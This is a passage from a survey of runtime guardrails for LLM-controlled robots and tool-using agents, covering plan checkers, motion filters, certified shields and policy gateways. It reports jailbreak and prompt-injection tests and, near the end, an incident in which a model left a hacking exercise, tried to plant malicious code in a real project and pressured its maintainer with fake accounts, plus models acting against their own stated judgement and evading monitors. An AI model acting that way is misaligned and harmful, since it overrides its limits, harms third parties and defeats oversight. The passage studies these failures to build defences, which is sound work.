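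Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, use the knife handover as an example of a danger that a physical filter cannot detect. The filter can keep the arm away from Ana's body, but a handover has to bring the object to her hand, and the filter has no information about which end is sharp. The plan checker would miss the problem too, because the step hand_over(knife, Ana) does not specify the grip. Designers would have to add the grip to the interface for the plan checker to check it.

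A language-based judge could work out that the handle should go first, but it is too slow to prevent a collision. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that, on a laptop, the motion filter took about 2 milliseconds and the vision-language model that names the object to avoid took about 1,146. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 1 mm while the filter runs and 57 cm while the model runs.

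### Why the planner should not approve its own plans

The simplest plan checker would be the language model that wrote the plan. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, in the block-rearranging experiment from the first section, which used a standard planning problem called Blocksworld. They also had GPT-4 revise its plans, with either GPT-4 or the symbolic validator judging them.

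| Method | Valid plans out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's first plan | 40 |
| GPT-4 revises until GPT-4, acting as judge, approves | 55 |
| GPT-4 revises until the validator approves | 88 |

Each loop ran for at most 15 rounds. The validator never approves an invalid plan, so a robot relying on it would have done nothing on the 12 problems left unsolved. With GPT-4 checking the plans instead, the robot would have acted on 38 invalid ones.

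The rate given in the first section, 38 of 45 invalid plans accepted, overstates how often GPT-4 accepted invalid plans, because it counts only plans from the final round and the loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved one. At an average of 3.48 rounds per problem, GPT-4 wrote about 348 plans and, as the judge, rejected about 248 of them before the final round. If all of those were invalid, it accepted only 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13%. Samani and Atkeson overlook this when they calculate that 100 checks by GPT-4 would stop only seven invalid plans. The loop still did badly because each revision gave GPT-4 another chance to approve an invalid plan.

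The experiment cannot show whether the validator's independence or its accuracy mattered more, since the validator was both a different program from the planner and always right about the rules. A second language model would have been separate from the planner but might have made the same mistakes. A follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), found that accuracy accounted for most of the benefit. A model performed well without any critique when it made many guesses and a sound validator picked a correct one.

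Newer models are much better at checking their own plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues had models from October 2024 check whether each step's preconditions held. On problems with three to five blocks, this raised the share of valid plans from 49.8% to 89.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 68% to 89.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no outside validator. Using a majority vote over five of Gemini's own judgements brought its result close to the one with a validator. On a hard delivery-planning task, the share of valid plans rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%. These models are now two years old, and current ones would very probably do better.

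When the rules are already written down, as they are for Blocksworld, there is still little reason to replace a validator that applies them without error. For an office, someone or something has to write the rules first.

### From an English rule to a formula

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, give this job to a second language model. Their system, RoboGuard, starts with three rules in English: respect privacy, do not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. The third rule becomes something a program can check in four steps:

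1. **Mapping.** The robot's cameras and laser scanner build a map of labelled places and objects, such as lobby_1, construction_area_1, lab_1 and person_1.
2. **Symbols.** RoboGuard combines the robot's actions with the places on the map. This gives symbols such as goto(lab_1) and goto(construction_area_1).
3. **Translation.** The second language model decides which places are hazardous and writes G(!goto(construction_area_1)). This is temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events. "G" means "always" and "!" means "not", so the robot must never go to the construction area.
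4. **Checking.** A conventional program turns the formula into a small machine with two states, "no violation yet" and "violated". It reads the plan one step at a time, and goto(construction_area_1) moves the machine to "violated" for good.

If the plan ends in "no violation yet", the robot may carry it out. Otherwise RoboGuard discards the plan and gives the robot the safety formula to follow. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the formula, whatever the planner proposed, but their proof covers only the fourth step and not the first three.

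A rule against blocking an exit shows how the translation can go wrong. RoboGuard's prompt offers this form for such rules:

G(goto(exit_1) → F(!goto(exit_1)))

"F" means "at some point from now on", so the formula requires that whenever the robot goes to the exit, there is a later step in which it is not going to the exit. The plan goto(exit_1), answer("done") meets this requirement. In the second step the robot is talking to the user, so goto(exit_1) is false and the formula, taken by itself, holds. A correct checker therefore accepts the plan, even though the robot is still in the doorway when the plan ends.

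The rule is about where the robot is, but the symbol mistakenly describes what the robot is doing. A symbol such as at(exit_1) would fix that. But a robot that blocked the exit for an hour and then left would still satisfy the new formula, because "F" sets no deadline.

The map's labels can also be wrong. If the mapping software labels the construction area corridor_2, the label gives the language model no basis for forbidding the area, and the formula that the checker enforces will omit it. The formula also omits anything the robot has not yet detected. In one physical test, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard set no constraint to protect them and let the robot explore. It added a constraint once a person appeared on the map, which works only if the robot detects people before it reaches them.

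Other systems translate rules into numbers. In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), a language model fills in a form with the type of rule, an object, a distance, and limits on speed and turning. "Be quiet around the bed" might become a limit of 0.3 m/s within 1.5 m of the bed. The robot locates the bed with its camera, and a filter simulates possible movements to find one that respects the limit. The form has no field for noise, so a slow robot with a loud fan could meet the limit. Designers can add fields, but the form will still omit anything they did not anticipate.

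### How well RoboGuard works

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner, mostly in simulation. They requested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as hitting a person or entering a dangerous area. Some tests used attacks intended to get past the planner's own safety training.

| Test | Harmful requests that succeeded without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
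|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, simulation | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Under attack, simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Under attack, attacker can inspect RoboGuard, simulation | Not applicable | 5.2% |
| Under attack, physical robot | 100% | 0% |

RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks. It had no failures on the 35 harmful requests in the physical test, but that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, at 95% confidence.

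Much of the protection comes from withholding the user's request from the second language model, the translator, which works from the rules and the map. An attacker therefore cannot manipulate it directly. This separation matters because the planner and the translator were both GPT-4o in the test. RoboGuard's independence comes from its separate inputs and the conventional program at the end, so a gap in GPT-4o's knowledge could still affect both models.

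Since the program enforces the formulas correctly, Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to the formulas. Some tests, for instance, required the translator to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. When they stopped the translator from reasoning step by step before writing a formula, the success rate of attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, even though the proof held in both cases.

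### SafeGate: checking the command first

Some commands are unsafe before anyone has planned anything, and others leave out the fact that matters. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe SafeGate, which examines the command itself. For "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", it would work roughly like this:

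1. A language model lists the hazards of the task, the surroundings and the person. It includes hazards that appear only afterwards, such as a cup left where someone will knock it over. It also lists what it does not know, such as the daughter's age.
2. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template, written by people, that contains conditions for preventing it.
3. Fixed rules then decide. They reject the command if a severe hazard is unpreventable, ask a question if critical information is missing or no template fits, and otherwise authorize it.
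4. The templates for an authorized command become a contract. It contains conditions that must always hold, conditions for particular actions and conditions that stop the robot. A logic solver checks the plan against the contract, and a monitor checks it again as the robot moves.

The decision rules are predictable, but they apply only to a list that a language model wrote, so they cannot reject a hazard that the model leaves out.

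Obi and colleagues compared the first three steps with other systems on 230 written tasks, including 100 unsafe and 83 safe ones:

| System | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 0 of 100 | 77 of 83 |
| GPT-4o, asked to decide directly | 0 of 100 | 43 of 83 |
| RoboGuard, using GPT-4o | 39 of 100 | 62 of 83 |

Each system did best on the test its own developers wrote. RoboGuard's 39% on this benchmark is far worse than the 2.3% in its developers' test, which consisted of requests for deliberate harm. This benchmark also includes defective and incomplete commands, which RoboGuard was not built to detect.

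The remaining tasks were ambiguous, and the right response was to ask for more information. SafeGate did so for only 28% of them, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone. Part of SafeGate's advantage in accepting safe commands may therefore come from asking too few questions.

In another 30 simulated household scenarios, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard allowed 28. A system that refused every task would have done as well as SafeGate. The contracts, solver and monitor are the most formal part of the design but have the least evidence behind them. Obi and colleagues also tried them on a physical robot but give no success rates.

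### GARV: what "go to the lab" leaves out

The construction-area rule can fail even when the formula and the labels are both right. Suppose the only way from the lobby to the lab leads through the construction area. The plan goto(lab_1) does not mention the construction area, so the checker accepts it. The navigation software then drives the robot through that area.

Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, expand each action into the places the robot would cross and apply the same formula to the longer list:

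- plan as written: goto(lab_1), accepted
- plan with its route: goto(construction_area_1), goto(lab_1), rejected

The researchers built 28 test cases and hid a hazard in this way in 12 of them. GARV exposed all 12 hazards and gave the right verdict on the other 16 cases. This confirms that the method works, but it doesn't show how often real plans contain a hidden hazard, because the researchers put these hazards there themselves.

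Another test ran 14 cases through RoboGuard and the planner from its original tests. RoboGuard wrote the right formula for all four maps but still accepted two plans whose routes crossed the forbidden area. In five other cases it gave no verdict, because the planner described an inspection with two pieces of information, an object and a question, where the checker expected one. A formatting mismatch like this can let a plan run unchecked unless the robot treats a missing verdict as a refusal.

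If two routes to the lab are equally short and only one is safe, the navigation software might take the unsafe one even if the planned route passes a safety check. GARV therefore certifies a plan only when every route that the software might take is safe. It can also search for a safe route, and found one in 72 of 90 tests, but that helps only if the navigation software can be made to follow it.

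For a simple ban on one area, erasing the area from the map before choosing a route worked as well as GARV's more elaborate method in all 90 tests. GARV's method is useful for rules that depend on what the robot has already done, such as entering an area only after passing a checkpoint. All of these tests were calculations on fixed maps, with no moving robot and no perception errors.

### When there is no plan to check

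Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. They don't have to produce a list of steps, so a plan checker may have nothing to check, and safety then depends more on the motion filter.

In Agarwal's design, a vision-language model names an object to avoid when the task begins. A detector finds the object, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, which it moves whenever the object moves. The filter encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five more ellipsoids and alters any movement that would bring them too close to the object. The table gives average results for a simulated arm under six conditions, five of them with a moving object:

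| Outcome | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Arm disturbs the object | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Task completed without disturbing the object | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The filter more than halved the collisions with little apparent loss of task success, though the test could not rule out a drop of more than three percentage points. Agarwal counts a collision whenever the object moves by more than 1 mm. If only cases in which the robot touched the object are counted, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a physical arm, the filter reduced contacts from 11 in 16 attempts to 3, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

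A 27% collision rate is still far higher than a verified controller should allow. Better perception would help only a little. In one of the six conditions, giving the filter the object's exact shape and motion cut collisions from 22.4% to 18.4%. The filter does not cover the elbow or upper arm, and it only estimates how the joints will move. When it cannot find a safe movement, it carries out the model's original command instead of a safe fallback.

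Wrong labels are a problem here too. In 6 of 624 attempts, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected the wrong object. The average collision rate did not show these errors. All six involved the same phrase, so the robot would probably repeat the mistake whenever it encountered that object.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, do not use the separate naming model. They use the action model's internal state to identify which object the arm is reaching for, then treat everything else as an obstacle. With moving obstacles, the average collision rate was about 27%, compared with 71% for a filter that located the obstacle only once, at the start. Their filter stops the arm if it finds no safe movement.

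This makes the filter dependent on the action model. If the model mistakenly reaches for the knife instead of the spoon, the filter treats the knife as the target and stops guarding it. A filter with its own list of forbidden objects would block the mistake, although the task might then stall. *VLPSA* (2026) reports stalls in which the model kept trying to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch.

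### Are modular guardrails necessary?

Kim and colleagues conclude that robots built on large pretrained models need "modular safety guardrails". They mean modular in two ways. The guardrails should be separate from the model, with no shared parameters or training, and they should consist of separate parts for different kinds of danger. Their argument has four steps:

1. Robots in homes and workplaces will meet hazards that nobody listed in advance, and the worst ones are too rare to appear much in training data.
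2. Training a model to be safe makes dangerous proposals rarer, but does nothing to stop the ones it still makes.
3. An outside check at one level misses dangers at another, as the knife and the sudden obstacle illustrate.
4. The robot therefore needs outside checks at several levels, and nothing should be able to bypass them.

The plan checker and the motion filter also have to work together. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A plan checker with a fixed rule about hot objects near children would stop the robot while it was still holding the pan. If the plan checker instead sends information about the danger to the motion filter, the robot can keep 1 m from the child rather than the usual 0.3 m, slow down and put the pan somewhere else.

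Others hold that safety belongs inside the model, and they train models on human feedback, on written principles or on data chosen for safety from the start. They argue that a model that can recognize the danger a knife poses to a child can plan a safe handover, while an outer filter can only block an unsafe one. They add that any outer check able to recognize such dangers must also be a learned model, with errors of its own. The RoboGuard tests give this view some support, since GPT-4o's built-in training stopped nearly all the harmful requests that were stated plainly.

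The same tests provide the best evidence against relying on the model alone, because the model's own protection mostly failed under attack while RoboGuard's held. But RoboGuard's translator was also GPT-4o, so the improvement came from the model's role in the system and the information it had access to. This supports separating the guardrail from the planner, but not the stricter requirement that the two share no parameters or training, which RoboGuard did not meet. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different developers may share training data and fail together, and that a large model may respond too late.

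The argument for modular guardrails has not shown that they are necessary. An outside check is necessary only if the model's remaining errors are too frequent or too harmful for the job. A slow, padded robot too weak to hurt anyone, for example, might be acceptable without a guardrail. The argument includes no error rates, and its deployment examples are hypothetical.

The case for an external limit on a robot's movements is much stronger when the robot could break a person's arm. Testing cannot show that a learned model's worst errors are rare enough, and a motion filter responds in milliseconds. Samani and Atkeson make a narrower claim that fits the evidence. They argue that an independently verified mechanism can prevent errors that matter even when they are rare, while a system without one can at best limit the risk of those errors.

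The case for a separate check on what commands and plans mean is weaker. RoboGuard and SafeGate both improved on GPT-4o. RoboGuard prevented harm under attack. SafeGate refused fewer harmless commands than GPT-4o alone, but neither accepted any unsafe commands on SafeGate's benchmark. To show that a separate check is necessary, researchers would have to run a current model with the best available safety training on the same robot, with and without the check, and count injuries and unfinished tasks.

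## Software agents: checking each tool call before it runs

A software agent is a language model connected to programs such as a file system, an email account or a payment service. It reads a task, requests one action (a tool call), reads the result and requests the next. Other software carries out each call, so a checker placed at that step can test every call before it runs. The calls are separate, so the checker does not have to judge continuous movement as a robot's motion filter does. The checker's most important job is to stop irreversible actions, such as wiring money to a stranger.

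Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat the language model as an unknown controller and its software environment as the plant, the control engineering term for the system being controlled. They put a shield between the two that lists the calls permitted in each state, so the model is only an advisor. They build the shield from ordinary logs and compute a certificate for it, an upper limit on the chance that the agent does irreversible harm during a task.

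### Four facts in place of a transcript

A language model can base its next call on the whole transcript of prompts, calls and replies, which is far too varied to tabulate. Engineers therefore choose a few true-or-false facts that matter for safety, and a program works out from the transcript which of them hold. Baheri and Wei's main test environment, a simulated file system, uses four:

- whether the agent is in the protected production directory
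- whether it has permission to write
- whether it has confirmation for the change
- whether it has issued a destructive call.

Four true-or-false facts give 2⁴ = 16 possible states. The agent can read, write, delete, send or change file permissions. As a fallback, it can also halt at any time and hand the task to a human.

The agent's task is to get confirmation and then write to production. It can do harm by giving itself access to production before it has confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message.

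The certificate depends on four assumptions:

1. Once the facts and the call are known, nothing else in the transcript affects the odds of what happens next.
2. Harm is permanent, so an agent that has done harm stays in an unsafe state.
3. Halting is always possible and always safe.
4. The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model makes it.

Real systems can break any of these. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database, for example, may leave it unusable.

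### Estimating the odds from logs

For each pair of a state and a call, the shield needs the probability of each possible next state. Most agents already log their actions and the results, so engineers can estimate these probabilities by counting. If reading a file led to confirmation in 2,000 of 4,000 records, the estimate is 50%.

The number of records can depend on the outcomes, for instance when an agent repeats a call until it works and then stops. The usual statistical formulas do not account for this. Baheri and Wei therefore fix the number of records for each pair before anyone looks at the logs, then use exactly that many, starting from the earliest.

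Around each estimate they draw a confidence set containing all the probabilities that the records cannot rule out. Its radius is

β = √((2/*n*) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)*R*/δ))

where *n* is the number of records, *k* the number of outcomes the call could have, *R* the number of pairs with uncertain outcomes, and δ the accepted chance that any of the sets misses the truth. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes and 4,000 records, there are 96 pairs, and the engineers accept a 5% chance of error:

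- inside the logarithm: (2² − 2) × 96 / 0.05 = 3,840
- its logarithm: ln 3,840 ≈ 8.25
- radius: √(2 × 8.25 / 4,000) ≈ 0.064

The radius limits the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. Raising one of the two probabilities lowers the other by the same amount, so each can differ from its estimate by at most half the radius, or 0.032. The true chance that reading a file brings confirmation is therefore between 46.8% and 53.2%.

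When a pair has too few records for an estimate, the calculation assumes that the call will lead to the worst outcome on a list that the engineers must supply. The logs therefore don't have to contain any accidents, but the list has to include every possible accident. Leaving out an outcome that can happen breaks the guarantee, while including one that can't happen only makes the shield more cautious.

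### Bounding the risk of a whole task

The computer then works backwards from the end of the task, much as it does when filling in the ACAS X table. With no calls left, the risk is 1 if the agent has already done harm and 0 otherwise. With *k* calls left, the risk in a state *s* that is neither unsafe nor halted is

*V*ₖ(*s*) = max over permitted calls, and over probabilities *q* in the confidence set, of Σ *q*(*s′*) *V*ₖ₋₁(*s′*)

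For each permitted call, the computer shifts as much probability as the confidence set allows towards the riskiest next states, then uses the shifted probabilities to calculate the average risk over the next states. It keeps the highest average among the calls. This is value iteration that assumes the worst case for both the model's choice of call and any uncertainty left after using the logs.

The uncertainty grows quickly over repeated calls. Suppose a call never led to harm in 4,000 records, but harm is on its list of possible outcomes. The estimated risk is zero, but the worst-case risk is 0.032. If the agent can make that call ten times, the bound rises to 1 − 0.968¹⁰ ≈ 28%. Keeping ten such calls within a 5% budget would take about 160,000 records for each pair. The method is therefore much more practical when the engineers are confident that most calls cannot cause harm directly.

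If the bound exceeds the budget, an algorithm removes calls from the list one at a time until the bound is within budget. It prioritizes removals that reduce the risk a lot and would rarely affect a competent agent, and it tries to keep the goal reachable. It always finds a shield that meets the budget, because a shield that permits only halting has zero risk, but it may not find the least restrictive one.

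Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 cells with a hazard in the middle, where they knew the true probabilities. With a budget of 10%, one shield had a certified risk of 7.2%, while the true risk under the worst possible controller was 0.9%. When they repeated the process with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk. But the shield forbade 50.5% of the pairs, and would have forbidden only 25.5% if it could have used the discarded records.

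### Why a new model does not need a new certificate

The certificate remains valid when a company replaces its language model, as companies do every few months, because the calculation does not depend on the model. It assumes that the agent makes the riskiest permitted call in every state. A real model may choose among the permitted calls differently, such as at random or after reading the whole transcript, but the average risk of its choices cannot exceed the highest risk among them. Induction on the number of remaining calls then proves the bound for a task of any fixed length.

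The safety nets for aircraft collision avoidance, by contrast, were valid for only one set of trained weights. Baheri and Wei acknowledge that shields in general do not depend on the controller. They add a way to compute the bound from logs of an agent's ordinary use, without designing experiments to collect the data.

Engineers can keep the certificate only if the environment, interface, permissions, facts and definition of harm also stay the same. The assumption that the environment responds to every model in the same way is most doubtful when the environment includes people. In the simulated file system, each time the agent reads a file, it gets confirmation with probability one half. If a human gives the confirmation, a more persuasive model may get it more often than its predecessor did. Engineers relying on the old logs would then underestimate how often the new model reaches a state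 in which it is allowed to write to production.

### The file-system test

The logs for the file system came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that did the task properly and never took either route to harm. Baheri and Wei built five shields from the same logs and tried each with an adversarial controller that does its best to cause harm:

| Shield | Certified risk | Harm by the adversary | Pairs forbidden |
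|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimates as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that made the logs | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids any pair with fewer than 10 records | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

Two of the shields certified zero risk but failed completely. They assigned zero probability to any accident that never appeared in the logs, so they forbade nothing. Baheri and Wei's shield forbade about four of the 96 pairs, which was enough to stop the adversary. The scripted agent succeeded 99% of the time behind every shield, even the one that forbade 80.2% of the pairs. The less restrictive shields would help only an agent that works differently from the one in the logs.

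Baheri and Wei then put seven controllers behind their shield without rebuilding it. One was the scripted agent. The other six were Qwen2.5 language models of three sizes, each run with and without randomness in its answers. Every controller ran 150 episodes, 1,050 in all. In 39 of each 150, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out, an attack known as prompt injection. When the shield refused a call, the model could try again, and a fourth refusal in a row halted the task. The table gives the results for the scripted agent and for the language models without randomness:

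| Controller | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the seven controllers had an unsafe outcome with the shield, although 150 episodes per controller rule out only failure rates above 2%. The largest model was unsafe only when attacked. The attack succeeded in 31 of 39 episodes without the shield and in none with it.

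The shield made the 3-billion-parameter model more useful as well as safer. That model tended to give itself access to production before getting confirmation. When the shield blocked the call, the model often went back for the confirmation it had skipped. This worked only because a blocked call did not end the task. The smallest model was safe but achieved nothing, because it kept proposing the same forbidden call until the shield halted it.

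### What the logs cannot prove

These models are small and date from 2024, and Baheri and Wei built the environment themselves. The proof does not depend on how capable the model is, but the environment had only two ways to cause harm, and the engineers knew both. In a company's real systems, a more capable model is more likely to find a way that nobody listed. Suppose an agent is allowed to write files to a folder, and a scheduled job runs the folder's contents every night. The agent could write a script there that deletes the production data, without making a delete call itself. The certificate would cover this only if the engineers had listed it as a possible result of writing a file.

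People also choose which facts to include in the state, and that choice determines whether it is true that the rest of the transcript doesn't matter. They can sometimes use logs to show that this assumption is false. Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state depended on the previous state once they had accounted for the present state and call. With all four facts included, they found no dependence on the previous state in any of the 15 pairs of state and call with enough data. When they removed the fact about confirmation, they found it in four of seven pairs.

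The facts may be insufficient even if the test finds no dependence. The test can detect only the kind of dependence it looks for, and only in pairs that the agent has visited often. It cannot examine the calls that complete a route to harm, because the logs contained no accidents.

Engineers can allow for some dependence by stating a tolerance η, the largest total difference in next-state probabilities between two transcripts with the same facts. This adds at most *T*η/2 to the bound, where *T* is the maximum number of calls. With ten calls, a tolerance of 0.01 can add 0.05, the test's whole risk budget. The largest difference that Baheri and Wei measured in the file-system logs was 0.08. Chance alone could explain that difference, but a tolerance of 0.08 could add 0.4 to the bound.

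### Rules for single calls

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered a simpler version of this arrangement to all customers since March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each request and checks it against fixed rules. The gateway blocks the request unless a rule allows it.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule that lets only a user named John process refunds. The text gives the limit as "$500 or less", but the rule requires the amount to be less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless here, but it shows that even a short rule can differ from its description. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) says that customers can write rules in ordinary language and have software convert them, which introduces the translation errors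 that robot designers face.

The refund rule also considers each request by itself, so it would allow John's agent to make 20 refunds of $499, or $9,980 in total. Baheri and Wei's shield can take earlier calls into account, because one of its facts records whether the agent has already done something destructive. However, AWS's approach needs no logs, probabilities or assumptions about the transcript, and its decision on a given request is predictable.

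AWS describes the gateway as a checkpoint that the language model can't circumvent, and specifies that it covers all tool traffic routed through it. An agent that can also run commands on a computer with its own internet connection can bypass the gateway. Designers have to rule out such routes, just as they have to make sure that no second wire reaches the cart's motor.

### Soteria: checking the whole plan

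Checking each call separately cannot fully enforce rules that require an agent to do something later. For example, a rule might require an agent to read a file back after changing it, to confirm the result. If the agent makes a permitted change and never reads the file again, it breaks the rule without making any call that the checker would block.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, address this by verifying a complete plan before the agent makes any call. The plan is a flowchart with conditions. In one of their examples, an airline's policy allows an agent to cancel a reservation only if the customer booked within the past 24 hours and has not flown any part of the trip. The language model proposes this plan:

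1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
3. Cancel if the answer is 24 or less, and otherwise refuse.

Dafny, a program that proves properties of software, examines every path through the flowchart. It finds one that reaches the cancellation without checking whether the customer has flown, so Soteria rejects the plan and sends the model a description of the fault. The model can retry up to eight times. Dafny also checks that each call gets valid inputs and that the plan cannot get stuck.

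Verifying a plan does not force the model to follow it, and some plans never pass. Soteria therefore also checks each tool call against the same rules before it runs. When Soteria blocks a call, the model can consult the plan to find an alternative.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and office computing. Soteria had no rule violations with any of the models. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave these results:

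| Tasks | Finished, no guardrail | Finished without a violation, no guardrail | Same, best other guardrail | Same, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Office computing (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The absence of violations is less impressive than the success rates, because Soteria blocks calls using the same rules that define a violation. The result shows that the enforcement worked, but not that the rules were right. A language model drafted the rules from policy documents, and people then spent a few hours checking them for each set of tasks. While auditing the results, He and colleagues still found wrong or missing rules and corrected them.

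Checking each call also eliminated the rule violations in the airline tasks. GPT-5.4-mini broke the rules 13 times with an unverified plan, 12 times with a verified plan built from reusable parts, and zero times with the verified plan plus a check on each call. Adding the check raised success from 50% to 60%. He and colleagues did not test the check with an unverified plan, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on verifying the plan.

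Soteria is expensive in conversations because it makes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without a guardrail. The office tasks needed only one plan each, and Soteria cut the cost from 97 to 43 cents because the agent wasted fewer steps.

### Contracts in three layers

A plan that passes verification can become unsafe before the agent carries it out. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue from this that no single guardrail can make an agent safe. Their example is a robot that a caregiver sends to check on people in Rooms 12, 15 and 18. They divide the checks by when the necessary information becomes available:

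- **User layer, before the robot observes anything.** Does the plan match the request and the rules? A plan that disturbs someone during a rest period fails.
- **Operational layer, once the robot has observed its surroundings.** Is it still inside its operational domain? Room 15 turns out to be closed for a clinical procedure, so the robot skips it.
- **Functional layer, during movement.** Is each movement physically safe?

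Each layer's contract states that if an assumption holds, the layer provides a guarantee with at least a certain probability. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If each layer works 99% of the time when the layers before it have worked, all three work 0.99³ ≈ 97% of the time. Engineers can multiply these figures because each already takes the earlier layers into account, unlike the figures in the example of the advisor and checker that both fail in fog. If engineers know only that each layer fails 1% of the time overall, they can add the failure rates and conclude that all three work at least 97% of the time.

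No check of the plan could have revealed that Room 15 would be closed, so an agent does need checks at several moments, but this does not show that it needs three separately certified layers. Bensalem and colleagues accept that one component could contain all three stages, though they regard this as essentially the same structure. For an agent that only handles files, the functional layer has little to do. Baheri and Wei's shield checks each call against rules and current conditions together, just before the call runs.

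Bensalem and colleagues present a sketch, not a working system, and nobody yet knows what probabilities to put in the contracts. One problem they leave open is how to estimate those probabilities from records that are not independent. Baheri and Wei solve a version of this problem with a fixed number of records, but only for an agent whose situation can be described in a short list of facts.

### What models say and what they do

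An outer check would matter less if a model reliably refrained from actions it judged harmful. An incident during testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides evidence on this. In July 2026, AISI gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 left the exercise, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code.

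UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the results do not show how often the models would behave this way in public use.

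In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. They stopped the model just before the attack and edited its summary of the work so far, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it whether an attack would do harm. With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

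Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in three models. Even so, a model's stated judgement does not reliably limit what it does.

In a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Newer Claude models did so much less often, in 1% of runs for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the models had become safer or better at recognizing tests. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with newer versions, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for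 GPT-6 Astra, though Astra usually stated that the results of its calls were fabricated.

One possible checker is the same model, asked in a separate query whether a call is harmful. This would have stopped many of the attacks in the edited replays. It would have been much less useful in the original incident, because without the added evidence Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. A learned checker that reads such reasoning may accept it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

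A rule based on network addresses does not require deciding who is real. The institute knew which addresses belonged to the exercise, so a gateway could have blocked anything sent elsewhere, whatever the model concluded about the maintainer. The agents needed the internet to download tools, but a rule can allow downloads from a few named sites and block new accounts, messages and code submissions. The institute is now adding finer network controls, along with monitoring that can block actions during a test.

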